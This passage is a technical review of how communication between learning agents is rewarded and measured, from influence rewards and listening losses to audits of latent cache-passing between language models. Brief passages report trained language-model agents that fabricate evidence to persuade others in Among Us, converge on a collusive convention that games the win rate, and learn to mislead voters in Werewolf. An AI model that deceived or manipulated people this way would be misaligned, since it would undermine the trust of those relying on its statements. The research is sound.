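Here $e$ is the ordinary reward from the game, $c$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. For each other agent $j$, which observes $s^j$, the formula uses a Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Message Effect does, to compare two sets of probabilities for $j$'s actions. The first is conditioned on the symbol that $k$ sent, and the second is an average over the symbols that $k$ could have sent. Averaging the divergence over $k$'s symbols gives the mutual information between symbol and action in that situation, as CIC does.

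Suppose the listener goes left with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.2 after symbol 2. A speaker that sends both symbols equally often earns a similar amount for each, but one that sends symbol 1 in 95 per cent of rounds earns 0.006 for it and 1.131 for symbol 2. A speaker that always sends the same symbol earns nothing, but one that chooses between the symbols by coin toss earns as much as one that uses them to report something the listener cannot see. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes a similar point, that the reward is for causal effect whether or not it benefits anyone.

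Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where five agents earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent learns from its own reward and does best in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others. The table gives the five agents' combined final reward.

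| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89 | 485 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from each agent's own predictions of the others | 392 | 588 |

In the first influence experiment, one agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples out of their sight. The agents in the last row also influenced one another through actions, but each calculated its own reward without access to the others' networks.

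The agents in the first row had no message channel, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding influential messages. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same channel but learned what to send from the game reward alone. In both games, the agents with the influence reward learned faster than these agents and collected more for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting had $\alpha = 0$, so the influence reward alone trained the choice of symbols.

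Collective reward is also a flawed measure, because in Harvest it rises if one agent never learns to pick apples, since fewer agents then deplete the supply. Jaques and colleagues dropped the training runs in which this happened. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the apples, and the influence agents still scored higher.

### What happened to the two message-action scores

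Agents trained with the influence reward had higher speaker consistency than agents trained without it. Part of the increase may be a by-product of learning the game better, since these agents, like those in the matrix game, computed their messages and actions from shared layers.

Agents trained without the influence reward showed almost no instantaneous coordination between symbols and other agents' actions. Agents trained with it showed a lot, but only when Jaques and colleagues limited the analysis to time steps with at least average influence. This restriction favours a high score because it selects the steps at which the message changed the listener's action probabilities most.

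An agent's influence was above its mean in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners attend to a speaker only when it benefits them. But the formula can produce the same pattern with a listener that responds to each symbol the same way at every step. When the speaker in the example sends symbol 1 in 95 per cent of rounds, its mean influence is 0.062, and its influence exceeds that only in the 5 per cent of rounds when it sends symbol 2. Knowing how often the agents sent each symbol would help to decide between these explanations.

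### A listener that is free to ignore messages

One agent can influence another through its actions without cooperating, for instance by standing in its way. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is different. The listener can ignore a message, and only the game reward trains its actions. It should therefore respond only to messages that help it earn reward, so the speaker can gain influence only by sending useful information.

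As evidence, they compared 100 combinations of settings and random starts. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations fit the argument, but agents that learned the game well for other reasons might also have become more responsive to everything in their input.

The argument depends on a listener that keeps learning from its own reward. Even then, nothing discourages responses that don't reduce its reward. If two actions are equally good, a symbol can make the listener switch from one to the other without being useful. Jaques and colleagues are optimistic only about repeated encounters, where a speaker that misled its listener would lose influence over time.

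In the experiment without messages, they also tried giving the influence reward to the agent being influenced, and the best setting for Cleanup included this. An agent with this reward has a reason to react even when reacting doesn't help it in the game. Eccles and colleagues gave agents a similar incentive to react to messages.

### One loss for speaking and one for listening

Eccles and colleagues added two losses (quantities that training tries to reduce) to the ordinary objective. They wanted to break the deadlock between a speaker that sends random symbols and a listener that ignores them. If one agent starts to give the symbols some meaning, the other has something to learn from.

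The signalling loss applies to the speaker:

$$L_{ps} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\, H(\bar\pi_M) - \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big].$$

$H(\bar\pi_M)$ is the entropy of the speaker's messages over all situations, and $H(m \mid x)$ is their entropy given the speaker's history $x$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The loss is low if the speaker uses its symbols about equally often overall but is fairly predictable in any one situation. Maximising the mutual information between message and history directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum requires complete certainty in each situation, where the gradient becomes infinite. They therefore set a target for the entropy within situations, typically about half the maximum entropy.

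With two symbols, two equally common situations, $\lambda = 1$ and a target of 0.347 nats, three invented speakers get these losses.

| Speaker | Entropy overall | Entropy within situations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.573 |
| Always sends symbol 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Sends symbol 1 with probability 0.9 in one situation and 0.1 in the other | 0.693 | 0.325 | −0.693 |

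The listening loss is

$$L_{pl} = -\sum_a \big|\,\pi_A(a \mid x) - \bar\pi_A(a \mid x')\,\big| ,$$

where $x$ is now the listener's history and $x'$ is the same history without any messages. To get the second term, Eccles and colleagues run the listener's network with zeros in place of the messages. An additional loss trains its output for these zeros to match the listener's average behaviour, which makes the zero vector a familiar input. The loss covers all earlier messages. A version that removed only the latest one brought no improvement over the baseline.

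If both symbols are equally common, the listener in the earlier example goes left with an average probability of 0.55, and its listening loss is −0.7 after either symbol. Suppose symbol 1 means "the treasure is on the left". A listener with the opposite habit, which goes left with probability 0.2 after symbol 1 and 0.9 after symbol 2, also gets −0.7, even though it usually walks away from the treasure.

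Eccles and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that most policies with the best possible values on these losses don't earn high reward, and that most ways of making actions depend on messages are actively unhelpful. They intended the losses only to get the agents to start using the channel, so that they could then learn a useful code from the game reward.

### Results with and without the losses

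In the first task, the speaker and the listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and both get a reward of 1 if the listener names the sum of the digits. Without communication, the best possible average reward is 0.1.

The second task, Treasure Hunt, has four tunnels with treasure at the bottom of one. One agent can find the treasure quickly but never reach it, while the other can reach it but needs a long search to find it. Each agent sends one of five symbols at each step, and the treasure moves to a random tunnel after each success.

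Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs in each condition. They counted a run as good if its reward was above 0.2 for the digits or above 13 in Treasure Hunt. In Treasure Hunt, 13 was the highest reward in 50 runs without a channel.

| Added losses | Good runs, digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
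| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The losses mainly made communication more likely to start. Among the good runs in Treasure Hunt, average reward rose only from 14.67 with neither loss to 15.41 with both. Many pairs learned only a limited code, such as one in which the speaker reported on a single tunnel and the listener had to search the others.

Rewarding the speaker for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done, produced no good runs with the digits and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues explain that it failed with the digits because, for a given listener, the most influential way to choose symbols is unrelated to the digit the speaker sees.

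### The reviewers' doubt

One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper and published its reviews, questioned the long-term usefulness of the losses, especially the one for listening. The reviewer wrote that changing strategy doesn't necessarily mean an agent has listened, and that not changing it doesn't make the agent a poor listener. The reviewer called this a minor concern because the field was still working on toy examples.

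Both parts of the doubt seem right. The listener that walks away from the treasure reacts strongly to messages it has misunderstood. The navigating agent discussed earlier was probably right to ignore messages once its goal was in view, but a listening loss would push it to react anyway. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky had a related concern about treating messages as commands.

Neither the published reviews nor the paper contains a direct reply. The other two reviewers raised their scores after reading the rebuttal, but they mostly mention the comparison with Jaques and colleagues. In its meta-review, NeurIPS (2019) asked for that comparison in Treasure Hunt whatever the result, and the final paper includes it. In their conclusion, Eccles and colleagues raise the related problem that both losses could make an agent easier to exploit through the channel if the agents' interests partly conflict.

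### The same score as target and as evidence

If a listening loss raises a listener's CIC from 0.01 to 0.275 nats, the increase shows that the listener now reacts to messages, as the loss trained it to do, but not that reacting helps. Testing whether it helps requires a check that an agent can't pass merely by reacting, such as the task reward or a measure left out of training.

Eccles and colleagues made several such checks. They compared rewards with what agents can earn without a channel, and in the digit task they also calculated how much each agent stood to gain from using the channel. The listener's potential gain is the reward of the best possible listener with the current speaker, minus the best reward without messages. The speaker's potential gain is the reward of the best possible speaker with the current listener, minus that of a random speaker. With the listening loss alone, the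 speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed, so the listener's early reactions seem to have given the speaker an incentive to send informative symbols.

They also intervened on two trained pairs in Treasure Hunt. After 100 steps, they replaced all further messages with the symbol most strongly linked to one tunnel. In the pair with the median reward, the listener reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone. In the best pair, it took 41 steps instead of 85. Because the listening loss rewards any change in behaviour, the informative result is that the listeners went to the tunnel linked to the symbol. Repeating the test with a symbol for a different tunnel would rule out the possibility that any constant message has this effect.

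Jaques and colleagues' main check was collective reward. It is especially independent in Cleanup, where the game reward was not used directly to train the choice of symbols. Instantaneous coordination is a weaker check because it measures nearly the same dependence as the influence reward. But even collective reward does not show how the influence reward helped, since an extra reward can also change how agents explore. Changing the trained agents' messages and measuring the loss of reward would have tested this directly.

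By contrast, Hu and Krishnamachari use such measures only after training. They measure positive listening as the reward gained when communication is switched on, and speaker consistency as the similarity of messages about the same kind of event.

### Language models rewarded for reading and persuading others

Researchers still train on terms of this kind, now often with language models. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates must discover which player is secretly killing them. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. With $q$ for a vote against the true imposter and $\tau^k$ for everything that crewmate $k$ has observed and done, the listening loss and speaking reward are

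$$L_L = -\ln \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)\,, \qquad r_t^s = B_t - B_{t'}\,, \qquad B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k),$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If three crewmates' probabilities for the imposter go from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the speaker earns 0.5.

These terms reward correct beliefs, so a crewmate gains nothing by following a misleading accusation, which answers much of the NeurIPS reviewer's doubt. But a low listening loss isn't evidence of listening either, because a crewmate that saw the murder can identify the killer without reading any messages.

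Sarkar and colleagues judged the result by win rate. Agents trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained on the game reward alone. Most of that gain came with the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The crewmates often made up evidence to convince the others, and the speaking reward does not discourage this if the accusation is correct.

Win rate can also mislead. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes agreed to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of training, but would fail against an imposter that knew the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by including one crewmate that did not learn with the others.

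Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on similar games, including Werewolf. In one experiment the model played a Minion, whose task is to turn the other players' votes away from the hidden werewolf. All five models tested got better at this with training, and the werewolf side won more often. The other players could ignore the Minion, but following it hurt them. Jaques and colleagues' argument requires that listeners can become more sceptical, but these players had no chance to do so because they were apparently pretrained models that did not learn from the games.

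For full games, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the players on one side for identifying hidden roles and for moving group decisions in a useful direction. They left the game's result out of the reward and used it as a check. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1.0, and the influence score rose from about 0.10 to above 0.60.

This is much better evidence than the influence score alone. However, a single trained model controlled every player on the winning side, and Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates developed their silent convention under the same condition. Replacing one teammate with a model from outside the training would show how much of the win rate depends on such a convention.

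## Testing whether language models use the internal states they receive

The language models in Werewolf and Among Us exchange text, which anyone can read. In some newer systems, one model passes its internal states to another without turning them into words. Researchers cannot read these latent messages, so they rely even more on changing a message and watching how the listener responds.

### What one model passes to another

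*Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys such systems and groups their messages into embeddings (the vectors that represent words at a model's input), hidden states and key-value caches. As a language model reads or writes text, each layer calculates a key and a value, like those in TarMAC, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The model stores both in the cache to avoid calculating them again. Each token takes up 144 KiB in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). The cache for a text of 500 tokens is therefore about 70 MiB.

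*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS, the system that researchers have tested most closely. It works as follows:

1. The speaker reads its instructions and the question, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of writing words, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and repeats this for a set number of steps. These steps, called latent thoughts, add more entries to the cache.
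3. The whole cache goes to the listener, another copy of the same model.
4. The listener places this cache in front of its own and continues from there. The last agent writes the answer in words.

According to a theorem in the paper, the listener's outputs are the same as if it had received the speaker's outputs directly. If so, the transfer loses nothing, but a listener can still ignore part of what it receives.

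Rossi and colleagues put LatentMAS's average gain over communication in text at 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points. Such a gain could come from what the speaker worked out, but it could also come from the extra computation or from a cache that makes the listener more likely to answer in the required format. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) controls for extra reasoning by letting the listener revise its answer without a message. If, out of 100 questions, messages correct 12 answers that the control gets wrong and spoil 5 that it gets right, the gain from communication is 7 percentage points. But this control does not show whether the listener needed those particular messages.

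### Four settings and five measures

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS in July 2026 with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They kept the listener's question and instructions the same and changed only the message, in four settings:

- no message;
- a mismatched message of similar length, which the speaker had produced for another question in the same test set;
- a self-generated message, which the listener had produced through the same channel with the same amount of computation;
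- the correct message.

They built five measures from these settings.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The correct message and whether the speaker's own answer is right | Whether the message contains information about the speaker |
| Positive listening | The listener's predictions with the correct message and with none | Whether message presence matters |
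| Causal influence of communication | The listener's predictions with the correct and a mismatched message | Whether message identity matters |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the correct message minus accuracy with a mismatched one | Whether the right content helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the correct message minus accuracy with a self-generated one | Whether a separate speaker helps |

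Positive signalling has the same limits as a probe. The two measures of predictions use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The third measure has the same name as the 2019 score but draws its alternative messages from other questions, so a fixed message for each question doesn't automatically score 0.

With $A$ for accuracy, the total effect of the message splits into two parts:

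$$A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{mismatched}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{mismatched}}).$$

The table gives the results in percentage points for GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). Each run repeats the same questions with new random choices of words.

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Runs | Total effect | Mismatched against none | Correct against mismatched |
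|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, the total effect of −1 point is the sum of two larger, opposite effects. Receiving a message about another question lowered the smaller model's score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with a message about the right question recovered 5.17 of them. The 95 per cent intervals for both effects exclude zero. On MATH-500, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

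These samples are small. The 15 points on MATH-500 correspond to nine questions out of 60, and the 6.67 points for content correspond to four, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50 points. For the larger model, the interval for content on MATH-500 includes zero, as do its intervals on ARC-Challenge. Zhang and Emu also tested whether any content effect or self-substitution gap on GSM8K and MATH-500 was negligible, which they defined as within 1 point of zero, but none of the intervals was narrow enough to show this. In several cases, then, the data don't show whether the right content helped or made no practical difference.

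On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2.00 points lower with the speaker's message than with one it generated itself, though the interval for this difference includes zero. The right content helped on GSM8K, but there is no evidence that it had to come from a separate speaker.

On MATH-500, the larger model did 10.00 points better with the speaker's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. But the total effect, the gain over receiving no message, was also 10.00 points. The model therefore did no better with its own messages than with none, and about 8 points worse than with the speaker's messages about other problems. Whatever helped seems to have been common to all the speaker's messages, but even that is tentative because the result comes from one run of 40 questions.

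### Facts that only the speaker has

If mismatching a message does no harm, the listener either cannot use the channel or doesn't need to. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) introduces a task in which the listener cannot succeed without the message.

The speaker sees four facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", in which the name and the signal word are random seven-letter strings. The listener sees only a question that names one signal word and asks which of four names, labelled A to D, goes with it. Because the strings are new each time, the listener cannot have learned the answer in training. The researchers tested LatentMAS as a chain of four agents and replaced the cache that reached the last one.

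With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from facts that were in the same format but could not answer the question, it got 23.4 to 25.2 per cent right, about what guessing would give. Three other models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4, also scored close to 100 per cent with the correct cache, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 84 to 86 per cent.

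With a cache from another example, Qwen3-8B got only about 11 per cent right, well below chance. It gave the letter that was correct for that other example in about 64 per cent of cases, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache held the irrelevant facts. The listener was evidently using the cache even when it answered incorrectly.

Gazzaev and colleagues obtained a similar result with diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole text. When they replaced one of the speaker's facts, the listener changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of examples and chose the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 per cent.

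Cheng and colleagues also gave the listener the private facts as ordinary text. The listener then answered every question correctly with either the correct cache or a mismatched one. Because the score was already perfect, the test could not have detected a further benefit from the correct cache. But it does show that the mismatched cache stopped causing errors once the listener had the facts as text.

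### Why a genuine cache is a better control than zeros or noise

Mismatching only reassigns the caches within a batch of questions. The listener receives the same caches as before, each paired with the wrong question, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from an unusual kind of input.

Zeros do not have this advantage, and they also take attention away from the listener's own text. Suppose a token in that text has a score of 3, and 500 zeroed positions, each with a score of 0, come before it. If there is nothing else to attend to, the token's weight is

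$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+500} \approx 0.04,$$

compared with 1 if the cache were absent. Most of the attention goes to positions that contribute nothing.

When Cheng and colleagues filled caches with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the real values, accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell below 2 per cent. This shows that the cache affects the listener's computation, but not that the listener uses the speaker's content.

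The effect of zeroing also varied widely between models. On GSM8K, zeroing lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score by 78.1 points, while mismatching raised it by 1.1 points. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored 7.5 points higher with zeros than with the correct cache.

A mismatched message can mislead the listener, however, so a large gap between correct and mismatched messages doesn't necessarily mean that the correct ones help much. In one of Gazzaev and colleagues' tasks, two agents each held one of the two scientific facts needed to answer a question. The listener got 72.6 per cent right without messages, 80.8 per cent with correct ones and 46.8 per cent with mismatched ones. Correct messages therefore raised accuracy by only 8.2 points, and mismatched ones lowered it by 25.8, which together make up the 34.0-point gap. Separating the two effects still requires testing the listener without messages.

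### Testing for equivalence

Cheng and colleagues then ran LatentMAS on benchmarks that the listener can attempt without help. They wanted to show that matching the cache to the question made little difference on these benchmarks. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show this, because poor measurement can produce the same result.

In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance and then try to reject two hypotheses, one that the true difference is at least that large in the positive direction and one that it is at least that large in the negative direction. At the usual 5 per cent level, they reject both when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Cheng and colleagues chose a margin of 2.8 points, based on the average gain that LatentMAS's developers report over communication in text.

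MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is one example. In five runs of 500 questions, the score with the correct cache minus the score with the mismatched one was 1.2, −2.0, 2.4, −1.0 and 1.4 points. The average difference is 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.817. For five runs, a 90 per cent interval extends 2.132 standard errors on each side of the average. It therefore runs from −1.34 to 2.14 points, which is inside the margin.

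The Qwen3 models passed all seven tests, which covered GSM8K and ARC-Challenge at three model sizes and MedQA at one. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the correct cache still had a small but clear advantage of 1.52 points. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, both intervals lay inside the margin, but the results did not meet the stricter threshold that Cheng and colleagues set to account for testing several tasks, so equivalence is not established for that model.

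This conclusion depends heavily on the margin. Six of the seven Qwen3 tests would pass with a margin of 2 points, but only two would pass with a margin of 1 point. The intervals cover only the randomness in the listener's answers, because the questions and the assignment of caches were the same in every run. When the researchers resampled the questions as well, the seven intervals widened but stayed within 2.8 points.

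The private-facts task is needed to interpret these results, because a broken channel or a test that cannot detect listening would also give a difference near zero. The task shows that the same models can use a cache and that mismatching the cache reveals this use. However, the test may not be equally sensitive to every kind of content. Looking up a name is simpler than using another model's half-finished reasoning, so detecting the use of such reasoning might require a more sensitive test.

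MedQA also shows how misleading zeros can be as a control.

| What Qwen3-8B received | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Zeroed cache | 60.52% |
| No cache | 64.20% |
| Mismatched cache | 74.80% |
| Correct cache | 75.20% |

Zeroing the correct cache lowers the listener's score by 14.7 points, but only 0.40 of those points depend on having the cache for the right question. Another 10.60 come from losing a benefit that any genuine cache provides, and the other 3.68 are damage from the zeros themselves. The full drop therefore overstates how much the listener depends on what the speaker worked out.

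Part of the 10.60-point gain comes from the format of the answers. Without a cache, 554 of the 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise, compared with 34 with the correct cache. Among outputs with a recognisable answer, the listener was right 82 per cent of the time without a cache and 76 per cent with the correct one. The unrecognised outputs may have come from harder questions, so this doesn't show that the cache made the medical reasoning worse. But little of the gain may have come from the speaker's medical knowledge.

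### Where the two audits differ

Both audits are preprints, and they overlap on two benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues' averages on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B can be split the same way as Zhang and Emu's. Their total effect is −1.60 points, the sum of −3.12 for a mismatched cache and +1.52 for the right content. Zhang and Emu found a total of −1.00, with −6.17 for a mismatched cache and +5.17 for the right content. The signs agree, but the content effect is much smaller in Cheng and colleagues' later audit.

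Sample size probably explains some of this. Zhang and Emu used 100 questions and three runs, while Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs. Cheng and colleagues also used a different source, the GSM8K training set, which the models may have memorised. That would reduce the listener's reliance on the cache. They therefore repeated the comparison for Qwen3-8B on 500 questions from the official test set and found an average difference of −0.64 points, again with no sign of a benefit.

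Each audit also covers something the other doesn't. Zhang and Emu compare the speaker's message with one the listener produces itself, and they measure changes in the listener's predictions as well as its accuracy. These changes did not occur together. On MATH-500, messages improved accuracy in runs where they hardly affected the listener's first token, which is unsurprising when the answer comes at the end of a long solution. Cheng and colleagues vary whether the listener needs the message, and test more models and other systems.

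A third group, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result for LatentMAS in *Draft-KV*. They measured a gain of 4.86 points on ARC-Challenge, of which only 0.60 depended on the correct message. They were proposing a competing system, so they had some interest in finding weaknesses in the older ones, but they used the same mismatched-message comparison.

LatentMAS's developers have their own evidence from an experiment that kept the latent thoughts but replaced the cache with text. Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy fell, but that the text was truncated to its last 128 tokens. On GSM8K, this version scored 85.5 per cent, while a system that both reasoned and communicated in full text scored 92.3. Truncation may therefore explain the drop. The experiment also compares a cache with text, not one cache with another, so its result can be correct without contradicting either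 audit.

### Three systems on the same task

Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the private-facts task. KVComm sends the cache from only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) uses a trained network, called a projector, to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, all with Qwen3-8B as the listener.

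| Cache received | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Mismatched | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Facts that cannot answer the question | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

When the facts came as text, the listener scored close to 100 per cent in all three cases. KVComm's listener used some of the speaker's facts, since it scored at least 7 points higher with the correct cache than with the mismatched one in every run. With C2C, the difference was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs, so there is no sign that any facts reached the listener. Comparing C2C only with zeros would have shown a gain of 17 points, which a researcher might have mistaken for communication.

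This is not a fair ranking of the three designs. Cheng and colleagues had to adapt KVComm to Qwen3, and they chose its layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped it. They tested C2C with a pair of models that appears in its developers' results only as a single point in a graph. Random strings may also be unlike the projector's training data, although it did no better when they put the facts into ordinary sentences.

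Wu and colleagues tested C2C with a smaller pair of models, using the developers' own trained projector. Both models saw the question.

| Benchmark | Gain over the listener alone | Part that depends on the correct message |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |

The gains are real, but almost none of them depend on which message the listener receives. Training the projector seems to have improved the listener much as ordinary fine-tuning would. Wu and colleagues found further evidence of this by comparing speakers of different sizes. From the weakest speaker to the strongest, the speaker's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, but the pair's accuracy rose by only 3.54.

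### Which parts of a cache the listener needs

A LatentMAS cache contains entries from the text the speaker read and entries from its latent thoughts, a distinction that *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes explicit. In the private-facts task, the listener may have needed only the entries from the text. Cheng and colleagues tried a setting of LatentMAS that discards these entries and passes on only the newest latent thoughts. Accuracy fell to about 3.5 per cent, whether the listener received the correct cache or a mismatched one. This suggests that the listener had been getting the facts from the text entries. But only about 19 per cent of outputs contained a recognisable answer, so the setting may instead have disrupted the listener.

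*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) also traces a private fact to one part of a cache. A trained reader recovered the fact with 99.9 per cent accuracy from the segment holding a log, and with 2.5 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed that segment. Like a probe, this test shows where the fact can be read but not whether a listener uses it.

When both models have read the same question, sending the speaker's cache entries for that question adds little. In a system built by Wu and colleagues, the speaker drafts an answer and sends only the cache entries for the draft. The entries for the question cannot reflect the answer, because each token's entries depend only on the text up to that token. On ARC-Challenge, the draft entries raised the listener's accuracy from 40.1 to 83.5 per cent, and mismatched entries lowered it by 45.9 points. When they trained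 the same system to send the question entries instead, accuracy was 49.8 per cent, and mismatched entries lowered it by only 0.17 points.

Rossi and colleagues studied which parts of a long text are worth sending. Three speakers read different Wikipedia articles, and a listener combined what they sent to answer a question. The listener's question determined which positions each speaker sent. When the speakers sent one position in 16, accuracy was 46 per cent. When the researchers instead selected positions using an unrelated question about a refused business loan, accuracy on the original question fell to 23 per cent. The messages came from the right articles in both cases, so the listener must have depended on the particular passages. This doesn't show that internal states work better than text, because the selected passages could also have been sent as ordinary text.

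A listener may also need only a small part of a cache. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) compresses the caches passed between agents. According to *KVMARK* (2026), it keeps 10 to 20 per cent of the positions. Zhang and Emu note that the compressed caches match or beat full ones on several benchmarks. But an unchanged score doesn't show that compression kept the right content if a cache from the wrong question does almost as well on the same benchmark. Repeating the comparison with private facts would test whether the right content was kept.

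## What the listener takes a message to mean

A listener might pick the picture of a cat when it receives symbol 7 and the other picture when it receives symbol 8. If replacing the message changes the choice, that proves the listener uses the message, and replacing single symbols in a longer message shows which ones matter. Neither test shows what symbol 7 means to the listener. The listener may have learned to look for a cat, for fur or for the darker picture, and all three rules can produce the same choices.

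### Agents that communicate about random noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated the referential game with photographs. The two agents see either the same two photographs or different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so the speaker may have to indicate one beaver while the listener looks at another. Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced this second version to encourage agents to develop symbols for kinds of things.

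A network trained to classify photographs first turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and each agent converts these into its own internal representation. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the representations as follows:

1. Calculate how similar every pair of photographs is in the speaker's representation.
2. Do the same for the listener's representation and for the input numbers.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between any two of these lists of similarities.

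A correlation of 1 means that two representations put all the pairs in the same order. The table gives averages over 100 training runs of each game. A run counts as successful if the listener is right at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
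| Same photographs, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The similarities between photographs were almost the same across successful agents, but differed from those in the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected the agents to keep the input's similarities, which reflect kinds of objects fairly well. Instead, photographs of the same kind of thing became less alike. This doesn't fit the harmless explanation that the agents had stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never requires it, which would have made such photographs more alike. Two avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

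Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers. The table shows how often the best pair from each game succeeded. Guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no cats or telephones, so the agents must have been comparing simpler properties of the inputs. In an invented example, one of the input numbers is 0.4 for a cat, 0.7 for a car and 0.2 for an apple. The speaker sends symbol 1 if the target has the higher number and symbol 2 if it has the lower one. The cat then gets symbol 1 next to an apple and symbol 2 next to a car. This code works for any two inputs, including noise, as long as both agents compare the same number. Swapping the symbols would always reverse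 the listener's choice, so this listener would do very well on any test of listening.

In a further test on noise, Bouchacourt and Baroni made the other vector of each pair the target, and the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. They take this as a sign that the speaker compares the two inputs, but how strongly the result supports that depends on how many symbols the speaker uses. A speaker that named each vector without regard to the other would change its symbol in about half the pairs if it used two symbols equally often, and in 99 per cent if it used 100 equally often. A clearer test would keep the target and replace only the other vector.

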